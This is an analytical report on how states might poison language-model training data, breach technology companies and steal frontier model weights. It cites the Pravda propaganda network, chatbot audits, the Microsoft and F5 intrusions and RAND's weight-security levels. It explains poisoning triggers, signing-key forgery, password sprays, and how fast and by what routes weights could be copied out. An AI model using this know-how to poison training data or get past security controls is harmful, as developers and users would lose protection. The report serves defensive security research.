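*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests later training removes much of the effect of poisoned data. The models' pretraining text included public discussions poisoned to favour one of two rival names. The poisoning resembled propaganda because it had no trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest model's preference for the favoured name rose by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, the rise was only 7.4 points, or about 40% of the original effect.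 Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of the effect. If that trend continues, propaganda in the pretraining text would have little effect on a large finished chatbot, but 1.3 billion weights is tiny by current standards.

Teaching a model a false fact also seems to take more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically began to treat an invented fact as true after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Less plausible facts took more documents. The documents were concentrated in the fine-tuning data, whereas a propagandist's articles would be scattered through trillions of tokens about other things.

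### The Pravda network

The closest thing to a state case so far is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The case involves neither a trigger nor a break-in. The network is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of the same name. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024, and CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original.

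*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has since counted more than 5.8 million in total. Output may have slowed in places. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the average was only 100 a day.

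The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, proposed in February 2025 that the network was producing content for machines. It called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. Its main evidence, according to the group's later *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, was that the sites were so unpleasant to use that human readers were unlikely to be the intended audience. At the time, the group's researchers were careful to write only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Bad design is weak evidence of that intent, since the operators of a site that copies articles automatically might be trying to raise its Google ranking or impress their funders with large numbers.

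Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Officials had therefore heard the idea, but the remark doesn't establish what Pravda's operators intended.

The best evidence of intent comes from a different operation, described in documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. Lautman summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the documents in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*. The plans included imitations of Wikipedia and other reference sites for AI developers to scrape into their datasets, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, at least one organisation working for the Kremlin has set out to corrupt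 training data, though the plans don't show that it succeeded.

### Getting into the training data

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers if the model learned it during training or if the chatbot finds it in a web search. A developer can block a website from search results in minutes but can't easily remove what a model has learned. Much of the alarm about Pravda concerns training, but nearly all the measurements concern search.

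The most direct study of training data is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It found 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

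Comparing forty thousand with the 250 documents in the earlier study is misleading, although DFRLab cites that study as a reason for concern. The study's documents all taught the same response to the same phrase, while Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects and contain no trigger. The experiments on false facts are a better guide. They suggest that the network would need thousands of articles repeating one claim, and that it would have most success on subjects nobody else had written about.

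A page in Common Crawl's archive is not necessarily used to train a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also reproduced a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. But it could not reproduce anything the lab tried from Reliable Russian News, another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them.

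Google identified a group of Chinese public relations firms, which it called Glassbridge, that spread state media through fake news sites. The operation failed to poison Common Crawl's archive because many of the sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved blank pages. DFRLab concluded that success in this kind of poisoning varies greatly and "often by chance".

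The lab couldn't test for Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. So nobody has yet shown that Pravda has changed what a model learned. Even so, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data, along with other sources under EU sanctions.

### Getting into the search results

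NewsGuard has tested chatbots by asking them about false claims and counting how many answers repeat them. An earlier NewsGuard audit used claims from another Russian network, and the March 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez used Pravda's. A month later academic researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Pravda's claims, several times each and from two countries. They published the results in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

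Two later studies tested related claims. The think tank Demos examined claims by a sanctioned Russian front organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream news outlets had barely covered.

| Study | Systems tested | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
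|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's earlier audit | 10 chatbots | 31.75% of 570 |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 5% of 416 |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models | About one in six of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% of 128 each |

The studies counted different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. NewsGuard's earlier audit also counted 29 answers with disclaimers, and without them its figure would fall to 27%.

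The choice of questions matters even more. The academic researchers complained that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last complaint seems overstated for the Pravda audit, since The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives a separate figure of 48.2% for answers that identified the disinformation. The other complaints are fair, but in their own study the researchers asked only 13 questions, all in English, on a single day.

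Of the 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story. The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so searches turn up whatever exists. They argued that if the network had groomed the models, its sites would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. ISD likewise found that popular models rarely cite the network, and NDR's journalists found citations to it in two of 30 queries.

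This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely see Pravda's articles. It's weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that other outlets have no reason to cover. GDI's researchers asked the chatbots whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI it hadn't, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report, and the chatbots found mostly Russian claims. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question, ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

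The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It reached that figure by multiplying survey results, search trends and assumptions about how people use chatbots, so an error in any of them would change the total.

Blocking known sites may do little to stop a chatbot from repeating their false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to ignore, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, perhaps because other sites had repeated it, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

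### How much control the attacker has

The SolarWinds hackers could pick their victims because their backdoor reported back to them. Someone who poisons web text gets no such report. The archive may miss the pages, the developer may filter them out, the model may not learn from them, and later training may undo what it learned. The process can take a year or more, and the poisoner can't withdraw the pages once developers have copied them.

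The attacker also has little control over who trains on the poisoned text, since anyone can use a public archive, including companies in the attacker's own country. NotPetya, which did far more damage, similarly spread well beyond its Ukrainian targets. A trigger phrase would make the attack somewhat more precise, but the attacker would still have to get the phrase into the input of the victim's model. The attacker could test the trigger on a public chatbot, but would have no way to check whether it worked on a model inside a defence ministry.

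Search results give a propagandist quicker feedback than training data does. Anyone can publish a false story, ask a chatbot about it the next day and rewrite the story if the answer isn't what they wanted. The developer can respond just as quickly, and neither side needs to change the model.

These differences suit propagandists better than spies. Pravda's operators don't need a particular person to read a particular answer, and the network costs little to run because it copies other people's work. Pravda is at best a partial match for Lohn's forecast about government hackers, because publishing propaganda isn't hacking and researchers tend to call the network "pro-Kremlin" or "state-adjacent" without tying it to the SVR, GRU or FSB.

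A government that wanted to control what a particular model learned would do better to target the smaller, curated datasets used in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get these datasets from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route much less. The attacker would need a recruit on the contractor's staff or a stolen password.

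## Stealing source code, signing keys and credentials

Chinese and Russian hackers have often broken into technology companies to steal source code, administrators' passwords, and the keys that cloud services use to recognise their customers, all of which can help them break into other organisations. These thefts usually leave the company's products unchanged, so customers won't detect them by checking their downloads.

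### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google found intruders in its corporate network. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attack came from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

Drummond didn't say what the intruders had taken. That April, a New York Times article reprinted by the Deccan Herald reported that they had taken the source code of Gaia, the program that lets people sign in once to use almost all of Google's services. The newspaper's source, one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, said that an employee in China had clicked a link in an instant message, and the website it opened gave the intruders control of the employee's computer. From there they reached the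 computers of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the developers' code repository.

The theft took less than two days. The intruders seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers, and may have found them in Google's internal staff directory. They copied the code to machines at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, without the company's knowledge, and investigators could not tell where the code went next. The website had exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed. A current browser would have helped, because the attacks Microsoft had seen were against Internet Explorer 6, and the default memory protection in version 8 blocked them. Google might also have limited the damage by making the repository harder to reach from a developer's computer.

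Accounts differ on what the intruders mainly wanted. Google said a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the intruders had got only account details and subject lines from two of them. The security firm McAfee thought the main goal was source code, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora*. The Japan Times (2013) reported that former US officials later said the intruders had also reached a database of surveillance court orders, which could have shown China which of its agents the Americans were watching. The three aims are compatible, since understanding a login system improves the chance of getting into other people's accounts.

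Nobody has shown that the hackers used the stolen code. Outside experts worried that the hackers had meant to put a backdoor in Gaia, but thought doing so would be remarkably difficult once Google knew of the theft.

### Cloud Hopper

Many companies pay another firm, called a managed service provider, to run their computers. The provider needs administrator accounts on its clients' networks, so a hacker who breaks into the provider may be able to get into all of them.

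In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over a campaign against such providers that had begun in about 2014. The accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems had exposed the campaign in April 2017 and named it Cloud Hopper. According to the indictment, the hackers installed malware on the providers' computers, stole administrators' passwords, and used them to log in to clients' networks. They compressed and encrypted the files they wanted before copying them out. Through one provider with an office in New York, they reached clients in at least 12 countries, in industries including banking, biotechnology and mining.

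The clients' defences failed because logins by the provider's administrators were routine. A client could have restricted what the administrators' accounts could do, but that would have made the provider's job harder.

The prosecutors said the two men belonged to a group called APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin, and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Neither man has stood trial.

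### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When a person logs in to a cloud service, an identity service issues a token, m, which is a short digital statement of who the person is. The token saves them from entering a password every time they open an email. The identity service signs the token with a secret key, k, producing a signature, σ = Sign(k, m). The mail server has the matching public key, K, and grants access if Verify(K, m, σ) is true.

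Checking a token's signature doesn't involve the user's password or the code sent to their phone. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore write and sign a token in any user's name, and the user can't stop this by changing their password. Unlike a stolen file, the key lets the thief come back for new files until the company cancels it.

In May 2023 Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other people's email with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft had meant the key only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But it had begun publishing its consumer and business public keys in one shared list without properly updating the software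 that its applications used to tell them apart. The key therefore gave the hackers access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

They used it on 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and some of the mailboxes belonged to staff who were preparing the secretary of state's visit to Beijing. Microsoft thinks the group limited its targets to avoid detection, much as the hackers behind the CCleaner and SolarWinds attacks had ignored most of the computers they could reach.

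The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, after the hackers had been in some mailboxes for at least a month. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded every access to a mailbox, and its security staff had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access. Few if any of the other victims had those records. Microsoft cancelled the key later that month. Its own systems no longer used the key, so any token signed with it had to be forged, which helped the company find the other victims.

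The most basic safeguard that failed was regular key replacement. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but postponed it, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

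Microsoft doesn't know how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement for six months.

The same group had been inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. It had earlier compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave that engineer a login to its own network. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are connected, though it has no direct evidence. If the group took the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

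After Operation Aurora, Google redesigned its login system to make such forgeries harder. Where possible, it now records each token it issues and accepts m only if Verify(K, m, σ) is true and m is in those records. A thief with the secret key could produce a valid signature, but the forged token wouldn't be in the records. The board noted that this doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login, because they can't look up the provider's records. It recommended replacing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, and storing them in isolated hardware.

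Google's researchers have linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora. They also linked that entity to a 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which hackers stole the secrets used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. Google told the board that the Aurora group had wanted to know which engineers wrote account login code and how companies managed the keys for login cookies. This fits what the New York Times's unnamed source said about Gaia, and suggests that some Chinese hackers have specialised in login systems for more than a decade.

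### The SVR at Microsoft

While the board was still investigating the stolen key, Russia's SVR broke into Microsoft too. The intrusion began in November 2023 with a password spray, according to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft confirms hackers breached their internal systems*. In a password spray, the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no single account has enough failed logins to raise an alarm. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that one of the passwords worked on an old test account.

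Microsoft had not protected the account with a second login step. The account gave the hackers control of an old test application that had far too much access to the corporate network. They used the application to grant themselves access to employees' mailboxes and read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said the hackers had first looked for information about themselves. It detected them on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after they got in.

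The hackers then started trying passwords and other secrets that customers and Microsoft staff had sent each other in the stolen emails. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used the stolen information to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. They had also increased some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, by as much as tenfold in February, after Microsoft had publicly exposed them. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported that the company gave investors similar information in an amended filing.

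Microsoft has not said which code the hackers reached. According to some reports, they stole it, but Microsoft confirmed only that they had accessed the repositories. It had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. The SVR had downloaded some of the source code for Microsoft's cloud identity software earlier, during the SolarWinds operation, as The Stack reports.

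### F5

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a family of products that sit between the internet and an organisation's applications. They spread traffic across servers and can check who is allowed in. The US senator Bill Cassidy said in a letter to the company that 85% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, use F5.

On 9 August 2025 F5 learned that hackers working for a state had broken into its network. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says the hackers had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP. They copied parts of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their products. The filing is dated 15 October because the US Justice Department had decided that F5 should delay the announcement.

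The remaining details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's own advice to customers, according to Claims Journal (2025). Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5* reports that the hackers then did nothing for months so that the records of their entry would expire. On this account they were inside for roughly 20 months, though F5's representatives told customers only that it was at least 12.

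Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's sources blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. F5 named no country in its filing, and US officials spoke only of an unidentified state, according to Reuters' *China blamed for cyberattack on US firm F5*. Some technical evidence supports the sources' claim. F5 gave customers a guide to finding Brickstorm, malware that Google associates with a Chinese group called UNC5221. SecurityWeek adds that hackers using Brickstorm stayed in their victims' networks for nearly 400 days on average, which is also consistent with the claim. China is therefore the most likely culprit, but the public case depends heavily on leaks, as does the one over Juniper's firewalls.

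F5 said it had found no evidence that the hackers changed its source code or the systems that build its software, and independent security firms agreed. That is fairly reassuring, because a company can compare its code with older copies even after its access records have expired. F5 also said it had no evidence that the hackers accessed certain other systems, including those used to develop NGINX, its popular web server software. That statement is weaker if Bloomberg's sources are right about the missing records.

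It isn't clear whether the hackers have used what they took. F5 said it didn't know of anyone exploiting the undisclosed flaws. But on the same day, US officials said a state was targeting federal networks and trying to exploit flaws in F5 products. CISA called the theft an "imminent threat" and gave federal agencies a week to install F5's latest updates (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Why source code is useful to a hacker

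Customers normally receive a program in machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A hacker can study machine code, but it lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to the program's parts. A hacker who has the source code can search it for the places where the program checks a password or reads data from the internet, and look for a case the programmer forgot to handle.

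CISA warned that the hackers who breached F5 could use static and dynamic analysis to find flaws, according to ITPro. Static analysis means examining code without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching how it behaves, often while feeding it millions of malformed inputs to see which make it crash. A hacker with the source code can build a version that reports exactly where each crash occurred.

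Hackers who steal a company's list of unfixed flaws don't have to find the flaws themselves. In the 2010 article about Google, George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, called a repository of such flaws "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow". The hackers who broke into F5 got such a list. Security Boulevard's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Spent a Year-Plus Inside F5 Systems* (2025) reports that researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks considered this theft more unusual than the loss of the code, because it might let the hackers attack customers before a fix existed. But the list becomes less useful as F5 fixes the flaws and customers install the updates, and F5 said it knew of none that were critical.

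Code doesn't have to be secret to be safe, as open-source software shows, and Microsoft said after the SolarWinds operation that the security of its products did not depend on keeping their code secret. But outsiders can report flaws in open-source code as well as exploit them, whereas a theft gives only the thieves access to the code. The code of a cloud service is particularly useful to them. Anyone can buy a BIG-IP device and reverse-engineer its software, but a program like Gaia runs only on its owner's computers, so without the source code a hacker can do little more than send it requests and study the replies.

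### How long the hackers stayed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The table compares dwell time and the strength of the public attribution across the five cases.

| Case | Dwell time | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | Less than two days to take Google's login code; more than two years at one other company | Google said the attack came from China, without naming the government |
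| Cloud Hopper | Not published for each victim | US indictment of two men linked to the Ministry of State Security |
| Storm-0558 | At least a month in some mailboxes; the key possibly stolen in 2021 | Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board link the group to China's government |
| SVR at Microsoft | Six or seven weeks | Microsoft named the group, which the US government attributes to the SVR |
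| F5 | At least 12 months, and perhaps 20 | Unnamed sources blame China; F5 and US officials named no country |

These figures are a poor guide to how long the stolen material stayed useful. The SVR was still using passwords taken from Microsoft's emails after Microsoft found the intrusion, and the source code stolen from F5 will help hackers for as long as F5's products contain much of it.

### The same clouds and logins at AI companies

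AI developers use much the same infrastructure as everyone else. Few own enough computers to train a large model, so they rent them from cloud companies. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when Storm-0558 and the SVR attacked Microsoft in 2023. AI developers' staff also sign in through identity services, and many of their networks depend on products like F5's. A hacker could use any of the methods described above against an AI company without knowing how a model works.

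An AI company could easily repeat several of these mistakes. Researchers create accounts for short experiments and forget to close them, as Microsoft did with its test account. Large AI companies also buy start-ups, and may connect a start-up employee's computer to their own network before checking whether hackers already control it. The Cyber Safety Review Board warned that hackers may target a small company after its sale is announced to reach the buyer.

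A stolen cloud credential could be more useful to a spy than anything on a researcher's laptop. Training programs run for weeks without anyone logging in, so developers give them their own credentials to read data and save copies of the model. A thief with one of these credentials can read whatever the program can, and the cloud company may mistake the thief's requests for part of the training. CISA warned that hackers who exploited F5's products might find such credentials, along with API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to other services. TeamPCP's malicious LiteLLM releases searched for the same kinds of secrets.

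It is less clear how much access Microsoft's stolen signing key could have given the hackers to an AI company. The board found that they could also have used it on other Microsoft cloud applications and on outside companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's login. The key would have worked only on applications that accepted consumer accounts or failed to check tokens properly. An AI company with such an application could have been exposed even if nobody had broken into its own network. There is no evidence that the hackers tried this, and Microsoft was confident that they had used the key only to read email. The key also did not work on everything in Microsoft's cloud, so it may not have given access to the storage where a customer kept its models.

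Investigators have not reported the theft of a model, a training dataset or machine learning code in any of these five cases. Google and Microsoft are both leading AI developers now, but Google was much less prominent in AI in 2009, and the code reportedly stolen from it then was for logging in. The cases are strong evidence that Chinese and Russian hackers can get into the companies on which AI developers depend, but only weak evidence that the hackers were looking for AI.

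The intrusions at Google, Microsoft and F5 also only partly support Lohn's forecast of tampering. Hackers reached source code at all three companies, but nobody has reported that they changed any of it. They may have wanted only to read the code, since a change would have left evidence for the company to find. Someone with the same access at an AI company could alter training code or data, but would run a similar risk of detection.

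When a cloud company improves its security, a single change can protect all of its customers, including AI developers. Developers still need to spot intruders who log in with a valid password or token. This would be especially hard for small developers. Even with the right records, the State Department needed a security team with three years' experience of suspicious mailbox activity to write its alerts.

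## Stealing the weights of frontier models

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, are probably the most valuable files an AI developer owns. Hackers who steal them can skip the training, which takes months and thousands of chips. If they stole only the source code, they would still have to train a model with it. Copying the weights leaves the originals untouched, so the developer may not notice the theft.

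### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argues that weights deserve special protection because they combine everything that goes into a model. A developer has to collect training data, work out good methods and pay for computing to produce them. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models announced in 2023. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 16 trillion tokens of answers, slightly more text than Meta used to train Llama 3.

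The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can block harmful requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it can't do this for a copy running somewhere else. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. An intelligence service could use it to look for flaws in a foreign government's software without revealing the target to an American company. It could also test attacks on its copy until one worked, then use the same attack on the developer's public version.

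The developer can't undo the theft. Microsoft made its stolen signing key useless by cancelling it, but nobody can cancel a set of weights.

### What a thief still needs

To use stolen weights, a thief needs to know the model's architecture, which includes the number of layers and how they connect. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Stealing it separately might not be hard, since an architecture takes up little space and many engineers have to know it.

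The thief also needs serving code, the software that loads the weights, divides the work among many chips and returns the answers. If the model has a conventional design, a good engineering team could probably adapt open-source serving software. An unusual design would take longer to support, and the thief's code might run the model more slowly than the developer's.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle for a spy than for a business. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take some more. A government could get these chips even though the United States restricts China's access to advanced ones. A company that wanted to sell the stolen model to millions of customers would need vastly more.

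The developer's know-how is the hardest part to replace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, says that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match the stolen model with an eighth of the computing after two years. The weights reveal some of the developer's methods, but a thief who can't work out the rest will steadily fall behind. A country that already has skilled AI engineers and plenty of chips would therefore gain most from a theft.

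Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal a method in a short conversation.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the files helps the defender. If a model has N weights of b bytes each, and the thief's connection carries r bits a second, copying the model takes

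t = 8Nb / r

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. For one trillion weights at two bytes each, 8Nb is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home broadband connection, copying takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A developer can therefore delay a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Researchers can often work within such a limit because they mostly need text or measurements back, and RAND notes that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. One RAND proposal would let researchers run any program on the weights but return no more than 400 kilobytes of results an hour. At that rate, copying out the whole model would take about 570 years.

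Compression weakens these limits by reducing how much data a thief has to copy. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits, a quarter of its original size. A thief may also need only some of the weights. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies the formula to these smaller copies.

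| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | 570 years |
| All the weights, four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 140 years |
| A quarter of the weights, four bits each | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 36 years |

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its files, and to set their limits accordingly.

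A patient thief could tolerate some of these delays. The hackers who broke into F5 kept their access for at least 12 months, long enough at 1 megabit a second to send out nearly two full copies of the model, or almost eight compressed ones. A thief working at that speed would have to hide the transfer among ordinary traffic throughout, and the developer might replace the model before the thief finished.

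Limits on individual accounts can also allow too much output in total. RAND suggests that a developer could cap the number of approved researcher accounts at about 50 and give each a gigabyte of output a month. An intruder would need more than 40 years to extract the four-bit copy through one account but only ten months through all 50, so the developer should limit the total as well.

Limiting the output of computers that serve the public is harder. For systems that have to withstand state hackers, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected installation in a year should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3,200 bytes a second. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second sends each user roughly 200 bytes a second, so each installation could serve only about 16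 people at once. Compressing the text would raise that number several times, but it would still be tiny for a popular chatbot. This may be why the experts RAND consulted disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and cheap and others saying they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

A limit on one set of computers does not protect copies kept elsewhere, which might include a backup on an ordinary server or a model that a customer runs in its own data centre. A thief with physical access to a backup can carry 2 terabytes out in a pocket.

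Models have already leaked through people who had permission to use them. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Nobody has linked the LLaMA or Mistral leak to a government.

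### RAND's attackers and security levels

To work out how much protection model weights need, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights or helping a thief reach them, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into a single operation, and defined a matching security level for each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

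| Class and level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Standard cloud security and a second login step |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Few people with access, through software that hinders copying |
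| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million | Dedicated machines and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, except for copies serving customers |

Insiders usually have little money or hacking skill, but they are in the third class because they already have access that an outsider would have to steal. At the matching security level, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Another 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own programs on them with limited output. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

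The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service may run operations of both the fourth and fifth classes. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A developer's risk depends partly on whether a government considers its model worth an operation of the fifth class.

### What would stop a top state service

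In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving the fifth security level was "currently not possible". It said that ordinary products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that developers would probably need help from government security agencies.

Many of RAND's recommendations would give an attacker fewer things to attack. The developer would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, in a guarded building where nobody works unsupervised, and would use only software and hardware from extremely reliable suppliers or its own staff. Copies that serve customers have to be reachable from outside, so RAND wants engineers to develop devices that can take in a question and return an answer but can't give out the weights. It also wants eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others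 fail.

The fourth level introduces confidential computing. A computer normally has to decrypt weights before it can use them, which gives an intruder a chance to read them from memory. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the best next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was still new on the chips that run AI models, and it did not protect the weights from someone who could physically tamper with the hardware.

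These levels are informed opinion, and nobody has tested them against a real intelligence service. The experts largely agreed on the first two but disagreed widely about the last two. Some believed the third level would stop everybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as a guide, not a standard that companies can claim to have met.

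RAND suspects that standard cloud services, which most AI developers depend on, can't meet the fourth level because that level requires a separate room for the developer's hardware.

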